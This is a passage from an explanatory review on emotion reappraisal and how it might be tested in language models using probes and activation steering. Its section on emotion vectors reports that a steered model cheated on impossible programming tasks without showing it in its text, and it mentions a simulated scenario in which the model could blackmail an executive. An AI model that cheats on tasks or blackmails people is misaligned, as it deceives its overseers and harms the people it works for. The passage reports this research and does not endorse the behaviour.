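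The evidence that reappraisal has lasting effects is mixed. By their own ratings, people who reappraised pictures kept about 30 per cent of their relief half an hour later, but the brain measurements conflict. Persistence is still a useful criterion for identifying reappraisal because the effects of distraction do not last well.

Many studies show that appraisals shift during reappraisal. That the shift predicts a later change in emotion is only a reasonable expectation, since the main studies measured both at the same points. Researchers could test it by measuring both twice after the reappraisal:

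E₂ = i + bE₁ + cA₁ + e

Here A₁ is how far the appraisal has shifted by the first check, E₁ and E₂ are how far the emotion has improved by the first and second checks, and e is everything else. If the appraisal drives the emotion, c should be above zero, meaning that among people who have improved equally by the first check, those whose appraisals have shifted further should have improved more by the second. Something else could still cause both changes. A stronger test would be to undo the new appraisal, as the friend's news did for the rejected applicant, and check whether the distress returns.

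Using a matched control is more a principle of good design than an empirical finding. Studies that have used one have had mixed results. The late positive potential (LPP) was smaller after people read supplied neutral descriptions than after they read supplied negative ones. But it did not differ when people tried to feel less rather than more.

Good controls are hard to find. *Emotion regulation and peripheral psychophysiological correlates in the management of induced pain* reviews studies whose control groups received anything from no instruction to a request to respond naturally. One study matched its groups more closely by having control participants focus on the emotion and how it affected their bodies and minds, which involved about as much silent speech and mental imagery as detachment did. But concentrating on a bad feeling tends to make it worse, so this control could make detachment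 look more helpful than it is.

People in a control group may reappraise without being told to. In *The consequences of effortful emotion regulation when processing distressing material*, people watched a distressing film and then rated how hard they had tried to reappraise it. The suppression and control groups' ratings didn't differ reliably. People asked to accept their feelings reported reappraising less than the suppression group, and there were signs that they also did it less than the control group.

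### Why the bodily measurements do not transfer

Decades of research on what makes people sweat can't be applied to a language model, because it has no sweat glands. Labelling part of the model an amygdala wouldn't make findings about human amygdalas apply to that part.

Researchers could look for an internal quantity that does a similar job, such as one that rises whenever something important happens, good or bad. They would then have to establish from scratch what raises and lowers it. Even a perfect counterpart would have the weaknesses of the original:

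- Skin conductance barely distinguishes the strategies. Zaehringer and colleagues found no reliable average effect of suppression (0.11) or distraction (0.00) on it, just as they found none for reappraisal. For distraction, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.45 to 0.45.
- Amygdala activity also falls during memory tasks. In a meta-analysis of one such task, which Sambuco and colleagues cite, the places where brain activity changed overlapped substantially with those found during reappraisal.
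- The LPP shrinks with effort and distraction, so a counterpart that shrank would leave the same doubt.

More detailed brain measurements don't obviously solve the problem. *Wired to Regulate* reports that people's capacities for reappraisal and distraction depend on largely the same networks, including one involved in language. The connections related to reappraisal were mostly inhibitory, while those related to distraction were a mix of inhibitory and excitatory. This difference might help separate the two strategies in people, but there is no reason to expect it in a system made of different parts.

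These measurements are useful because people can't easily adjust them to please an experimenter. The criterion based on responses that nobody asked participants to change has the same advantage, and it doesn't require measuring any particular organ.

### Whether people set a usable standard

Measurements of reappraisal in humans may agree too poorly with each other to serve as a standard for anything else. The consortium found almost no correlation among people's questionnaire scores, their relief and their amygdala responses. Burr and colleagues found that students who said they often reappraised showed no more of the bodily pattern of reappraisal than other students when left to respond naturally.

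Both results concern differences between people, whereas the five criteria compare conditions. A measure that is too imprecise to detect small differences between people may still detect a larger change in each person from one condition to another.

This reply solves only part of the problem, because measurements can also disagree when researchers compare conditions. In the experiment by Sambuco and colleagues, ratings changed in line with the instruction, but the LPP didn't. Some disagreement is expected because the parts of an emotion are only loosely linked. If all the measurements always moved together, a second one would add no information. But when two conflict, it can be unclear which to believe, so researchers shouldn't use a single result to decide whether reappraisal has occurred.

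The sensible benchmark is therefore what people do, including their failures. A system that kept 30 per cent of a change after a comparable interval would match the people in the picture experiment. Researchers who required it to keep the whole change would be holding it to a standard those people didn't meet.

### Reappraisal without the usual signs

A different kind of system might also reappraise without meeting all five criteria. Sicorello and colleagues note that even among people, different patterns of brain activity can support similar results. A system that isn't a brain could differ much more.

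A change in appraisal is part of what reappraisal means, so a system whose evaluation of a situation stays exactly the same hasn't reappraised, whatever it is made of. But the change doesn't have to last. A man with severe amnesia might decide that the people pictured outside a church are wedding guests, feel relieved, and forget the picture by lunchtime. He would fail the re-exposure test even though he did reappraise. A system that keeps nothing from one encounter to the next would fail for the same reason.

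Failing a test is evidence against reappraisal only if that kind of system would probably have passed if it had reappraised. But researchers could use this reasoning to excuse any failure, just as they could read both larger and smaller pupils as signs of reappraisal. To prevent this, they should decide before testing which criteria the system could meet, given its memory and available responses, and then accept the results for those criteria.

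Meeting the criteria can also be misleading. Most students in a picture experiment don't know how someone who had reappraised would choose between gambles an hour later, but a system trained on a great deal of human writing may have learned how such people talk and act, and could imitate them. Compliance is then a more plausible explanation for the system's behaviour than for the students', so researchers need to test responses that are hard to work out from descriptions of reappraisal. None of the five criteria measures feeling, so even a system that met them all without imitation might not feel anything.

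## Testing whether reframing works the same way in language models

A language model asked to reappraise a job rejection will readily write that the job was one opening among dozens. That sentence is little evidence that the reframing changed anything else in the model, just as repeating it all morning was little evidence that the applicant felt better. But researchers can record the model's internal activity while it processes the rejection letter, change that activity and run the same conversation again, which nobody can do with a person.

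### Reading and steering a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. A series of layers revises these numbers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Each layer can also use information from earlier tokens, through attention. The model stores what it computed for those tokens in the KV cache.

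Researchers look for directions in these lists that go with a concept. Suppose that h is the list for one token and v is a direction of length 1. The reading along v is h · v, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If each list had only two numbers, h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8) would give a reading of 2.6. A tool that takes such readings is called a probe. Steering adds some of the direction to the model's activity:

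h′ = h + αv.

If α is 2, the reading rises from 2.6 to 4.6. A reading shows only that the activity contains some information, so researchers use steering to test whether changing that activity also changes what the model does.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used both methods on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built 171 emotion vectors, each a direction associated with one emotion concept, such as "calm" or "desperate".

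1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. A character had to feel the emotion, but the story could not name it.
2. The researchers averaged the model's activity over all the stories for one emotion, skipping the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet.
3. They subtracted the average for all 171 emotions, which removed what the stories had in common.
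4. They also removed the main directions in which activity varied across neutral dialogues, since these had nothing to do with emotion.

The vectors differed mostly in valence. Their order by valence correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of the same emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this surprising, because the emotion words alone might produce a similar pattern.

A message about a painkiller is more informative. The user writes that he feels great, has just taken some Tylenol, has no pain left and would like help getting more. The two versions differ only in the dose, which is 1,000 milligrams in one and a dangerous 8,000 in the other. The early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the reading for the "terrified" vector was higher after the larger dose, especially just before the reply began. The user sounds equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector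 must respond to what the dose means and not just to the tone.

This resembles appraisal, but knowing that something is dangerous isn't the same as being afraid of it. The situation had also changed, whereas reappraisal changes how someone sees the same situation.

To test whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers paired each of 64 activities with every other and had the model choose one from each pair. They scored the activities on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. Then they steered the model while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would be chosen over it about 77 per cent of the time after "blissful" steering and 15 per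 cent after "hostile" steering.

This shows that the vectors can change preferences, but not how. Steering might have changed how the model interpreted the activity, which would correspond to reconstrual, or it might have changed how much the model favoured the activity without changing that interpretation.

The vectors also affected the model's behaviour. In seven programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent when steered strongly towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text. Valence alone doesn't explain such effects, because steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both made blackmail less common in a simulated office where the model could blackmail an executive.

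### Emotions that the text doesn't show

A person who gets bad news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues found no comparable lasting state in the Assistant, the character whose replies the model writes. The emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. They respond in the same way to the emotions of the Assistant, the user and characters in stories, so a high reading for "sad" doesn't show whose sadness it is.

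Some emotional context does carry over. In one test, a user wrote that his marriage had been either "hard" or "good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The model's later layers retained some of the difference between the two versions throughout the party description.

The researchers also trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, including emotions that the character hid or had no occasion to express. Random guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time.

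| Kind of dialogue | Correct |
|---|---|
| The character expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| The character hides it | 76.0% |
| The character discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| The character writes a story | 76.0% |
| The character discusses other people | 82.6% |

These results may not be evidence of a hidden emotional state. In ordinary documents, the passages with the highest probe readings had little emotional content, so the researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They also found a separate direction for deflected emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. That direction might help identify suppression.

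A lasting state could still exist in a form these probes miss. For example, the model might store it in the KV cache and retrieve it through attention only when needed.

### Open models and hidden valence

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's internal activity, so independent checks need models whose inner workings are public. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the extraction in two much smaller models, with nine stories per emotion. The vectors again differed mainly in valence. The best correlation between valence and human ratings was 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B.

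The correlation was strongest at different layers in the two models. In Apertus it was close to zero in the first half of the network and then rose sharply, while in Gemma it peaked at layer 16 of 42 and then fell sharply. Researchers testing reappraisal therefore have to choose the layer using separate data, because searching 40 layers for an effect may turn one up by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues did not steer the models, so they replicated the pattern of the vectors but not their influence on behaviour.

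Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, looked for effects of valence that leave no trace in the text. They built a single valence direction for each of seven open models, using passages about states such as relief and dread. A model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and described each of them six times. The researchers steered it during its visits to one zone, switched the steering off and asked where it would like to continue. They measured its preference as

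m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone).

If the model gives the steered zone a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.3, m is about 0.69. (These figures are invented.)

Positive steering made the descriptions more pleasant, so the model might have chosen a zone because of what it had written. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the descriptions without steering, then steered it only while it processed the finished descriptions of one zone. The text was identical in every condition, but stronger positive steering still made the model more likely to choose that zone, and negative steering made it less likely. The effect was clear in five of the seven models. It reversed when the researchers asked which zone to avoid, so steering hadn't just made the zone's name more likely to appear.

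The experiment shows that valence can influence later choices even when the text stays the same. It doesn't show that reframing can do this, because the researchers changed the model's activity directly and didn't give the model a new interpretation. A closer human comparison would be giving someone a drug while they read about one of two towns.

The hidden valence also seems to make the model treat the zone as good or bad for anyone who goes there, not only for itself. When the descriptions were about a woman named Maya, steering during her visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits. The ratios between the two effects in the three models tested were 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99.

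### Concepts of emotion or emotions

Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that emotions serve two functions, interpreting a situation and reorganizing how a person processes what comes next. A frightened person, for example, attends to the threat, decides faster and prepares to act. Goldenberg and Gross require both functions for a system to have emotions, but not a body or conscious feeling. They think that the Claude study offers partial support for interpretation and that the vectors are better described as concepts of emotion than as emotions.

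One objection is that the vectors are too consistent. In people, the same emotion can go with different patterns of brain activity on different occasions, whereas Claude has one vector for fear. This objection isn't very convincing, because the researchers got each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, which would have produced a single vector however much the stories varied.

Their second reason is more serious. They argue that a model's structure stays fixed as it processes text, that its attention doesn't narrow, and that the way it weighs new information doesn't change lastingly. On this view, an emotion vector influences the next word just as any other feature of the text does.

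A model with a fixed structure can still shift its attention, because it recalculates at each token how much weight to give earlier ones. An emotional passage can therefore change which words influence the next one, but so can almost any change of wording. To show something like fear, researchers would have to find that a threatening passage makes the model give more weight to threats in later, unrelated text, and that this lasts for a while. The hidden-valence experiment doesn't settle whether this happens. The cache contains keys, which help determine how much attention a token gets, and values, which are the information it passes on. When Berg and Kaiser separated the two, they found no consistent pattern.

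Some evidence suggests wider changes in processing. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a study in which Han and colleagues trained a small model to find its way through a maze and extracted directions associated with success and failure. Steering towards failure made the model interrupt its reasoning on maths problems with repeated self-doubt, become less confident in its answers and refuse more requests. These changes go beyond tone, but they don't show that the model's attention narrows as a frightened person's does.

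Williams raises a different problem, which is that existing tests don't distinguish valence from similar things. In the sense he uses, valence belongs to states that feel pleasant or unpleasant, or at least play the same role in thought and action. A high reading could instead reflect any of these:

- The model tends to choose something, as a person might prefer one brand of salt without enjoying it more.
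- It represents something as bad, as a person can judge that 10,000 deaths are worse than 1,000 without feeling worse.
- It represents someone else as sad.
- It is playing a character who is sad, as an actor does.

The shared vectors in Claude fit the last two possibilities well. Williams suggests steering a model towards different characters, such as a philosopher or an estate agent, to see whether it then seems to enjoy different things. If it does, that would favour role-play.

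Williams also proposes a painkiller test. A model would choose between buttons that raise its valence reading, lower it or do nothing, and researchers would check whether it presses the helpful button more often when its reading is low. Berg and Kaiser ran a similar test on one model, OLMo-2-32B, giving it a tool that removed steering. The model called the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering and about 7 per cent under random steering. However, the model could also read the text it had written, so it may have called the tool because its last answer looked gloomy. Williams's version would avoid this by having the model choose again before it writes anything.

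His objections matter less for some questions about reframing than for others. A new interpretation could change a model's judgement that a rejection is bad, and therefore its choices, even if nothing in the model works like displeasure. That would be a shift in appraisal but not reappraisal in the full sense, because there would be no emotion to regulate.

Asking models how they feel is the least helpful test. In another study that Williams examines, Ren and colleagues showed models transcripts of conversations as if they had taken part in them, and asked how happy each had made them on a scale from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings correlated at 0.47 on average with the models' choices between the same experiences. But asking a model how happy an experience made it implies that it can be happy, which may prompt it to play a character who can. A model's lower score on an anxiety questionnaire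 after a calming passage is early self-report evidence, and it has the same weakness as a human participant's lower rating.

### The rejected application as a test

None of these experiments compares reappraisal with suppression, but researchers could do so with the rejected applicant. Every conversation would begin with the same account, in which he receives a form letter and concludes that nobody in his field will hire him. The model would write as the applicant, so the test would concern how it represents his situation, not whether the Assistant has feelings. The model would then follow one of four prompts, and its answers would all be about the same length.

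| Prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Reappraise | Find another way to see the rejection that makes it less of a setback |
| Suppress | Describe dinner with his family without letting any disappointment show |
| Distract | Describe his bus route home in detail |
| Neutral rewrite | Retell the account in other words without changing its meaning |

Next, every conversation would continue with the same paragraph, in which the applicant wakes up the following morning and sees a vacancy at another firm. The researchers would take their readings only on this paragraph, because its words are identical in every conversation. They would then make several copies of the conversation and ask one question in each, so that answering one question could not influence the answer to the next, as it can with people.

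If reframing works in the model as it is supposed to work in people, the results should look like this:

| Measurement | Reappraise | Suppress | Distract | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated chance of a job at the next firm | Higher | No change | No change | No change |
| "Desperate" reading on the shared paragraph | Lower | No change | Little change | No change |
| Tone of a letter to a friend | Calmer | Calmer, if the instruction still applies | Little change | No change |
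| Choice between applying and retraining | Applies more often | No change | No change | No change |

The most important comparison is between the reappraisal and suppression prompts. If both make the letter calmer but only reappraisal changes the rated chances and the choice, the new interpretation has changed more than the style. If both have the same effect on every measure, "reappraise" may just be another way of asking the model to sound calm.

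Distraction should lower the "desperate" reading only while the model describes the bus route.

The test could also show whether a lower reading causes the bolder choice. If reappraisal lowers the "desperate" reading and the model then chooses to apply, researchers could rerun the conversation and steer the reading back up to its earlier level. If the model now chooses retraining, and steering just as hard in an unrelated direction doesn't have this effect, the reading probably plays a part in the choice. Researchers studying cognitive therapy can't reset a patient's beliefs in this way.

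### When pleasant words move the reading

A reappraisal usually contains more pleasant words than the thought it replaces. "This leaves me free to find something better" could lower the "desperate" reading because of the words "free" and "better", even if the model's evaluation of the rejection hasn't changed. Taking the reading only on the shared paragraph reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because emotional context can carry over into identical words, as the description of the anniversary party showed.

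Researchers could separate the effect of wording from the effect of meaning by replacing the prompts with four short passages. Two leave the rejection as bad as it was, and two make it milder. In each pair, one passage is flat and the other is cheerful. For example, a cheerful passage that leaves the rejection as bad might describe a cousin's lovely wedding, while a flat passage that makes it milder might say that the job required a certificate the applicant doesn't have. The table gives invented "desperate" readings on the shared paragraph.

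| | Flat words | Cheerful words |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection just as bad | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Rejection milder | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Comparing only the flat original with the cheerful reappraisal would give a drop of 1.4, but the full table shows that 0.8 of that drop comes from the words and only 0.6 from the meaning.

An even cleaner test would change a single number, as in the Tylenol message. One version of the letter could say that the firm had turned down 3 applicants, and another that it had turned down 400. Being rejected along with 400 others is much weaker evidence about the applicant. This would test whether the model's evaluation follows a change in construal, though the researchers would supply that change, as Lazarus did with his soundtracks.

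The suppression prompt has the opposite problem, because it mentions disappointment. Sofroniew and colleagues found that early layers responded to an emotion word in much the same way whether the user claimed or denied the feeling. Later layers responded far less to the denial. Readings from early layers could therefore make suppression appear to increase the emotion.

Imitation is harder to rule out, but testing with ambiguous sentences would make it a less likely explanation. Williams suggests testing valence by steering a model and checking whether it interprets such sentences more positively or negatively. For the applicant, the sentence might be "The manager looked at his CV for a long time." After reappraisal, the model should more often interpret the long look as interest. But Williams wouldn't treat this result as conclusive, because descriptions of gloomy people interpreting things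 gloomily are common in the model's training text, and the model could be imitating them.

### What the five criteria show so far

There is partial evidence that a shift in appraisal predicts a later response, as the test requires. Readings taken just before Claude began its reply correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings taken at the end of the user's message. But these correlations came from only eight prompts, and both measurements used the same vectors. The Tylenol message shows that an evaluation can change with the meaning of a text, but these results don't show that a model can change its evaluation by reinterpreting the same facts.

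A model's evaluation of a situation can differ from what it expresses. Claude cheated more when steered toward "desperate" without sounding desperate, and OLMo-2-32B once called the tool to remove steering while writing that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. Researchers still need to test whether telling a model to hide a reaction changes only its expression, while telling it to reappraise the situation changes both its evaluation and its expression.

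The evidence is strongest for changes in responses that nobody asked the model to change, such as cheating and choosing between meaningless zones. Because the text was identical, its wording can't explain the zones' appeal. However, all of this evidence comes from steering rather than reappraisal.

Researchers would have to test persistence within a single conversation, because a model without a separate memory keeps nothing afterwards. The effects of steering can continue after the steering stops. Berg and Kaiser cite work by Sauers and colleagues that detected traces hundreds of tokens later. But a reappraisal stays in the text, where the model can draw on it at every step, so the model could pass the test too easily. A fairer test would remove the reappraisal from the cache after the model had processed the next morning's paragraph, and then ask about the vacancy. No number of tokens obviously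 corresponds to half an hour, so the 30 per cent of relief that people kept is only a rough comparison.

Berg and Kaiser came closest to using a matched control. They also steered with random directions and with directions for indoor and outdoor, large and small, and fast and slow, all at the same strength. In the five models with a clear valence effect, these directions affected the choice of zone less than the valence direction did. This control works well for steering, but a reappraisal prompt also hints at the answer the experimenter wants. A stricter control would ask the model to make the applicant feel better without changing what the rejection means, for example by describing a good meal.
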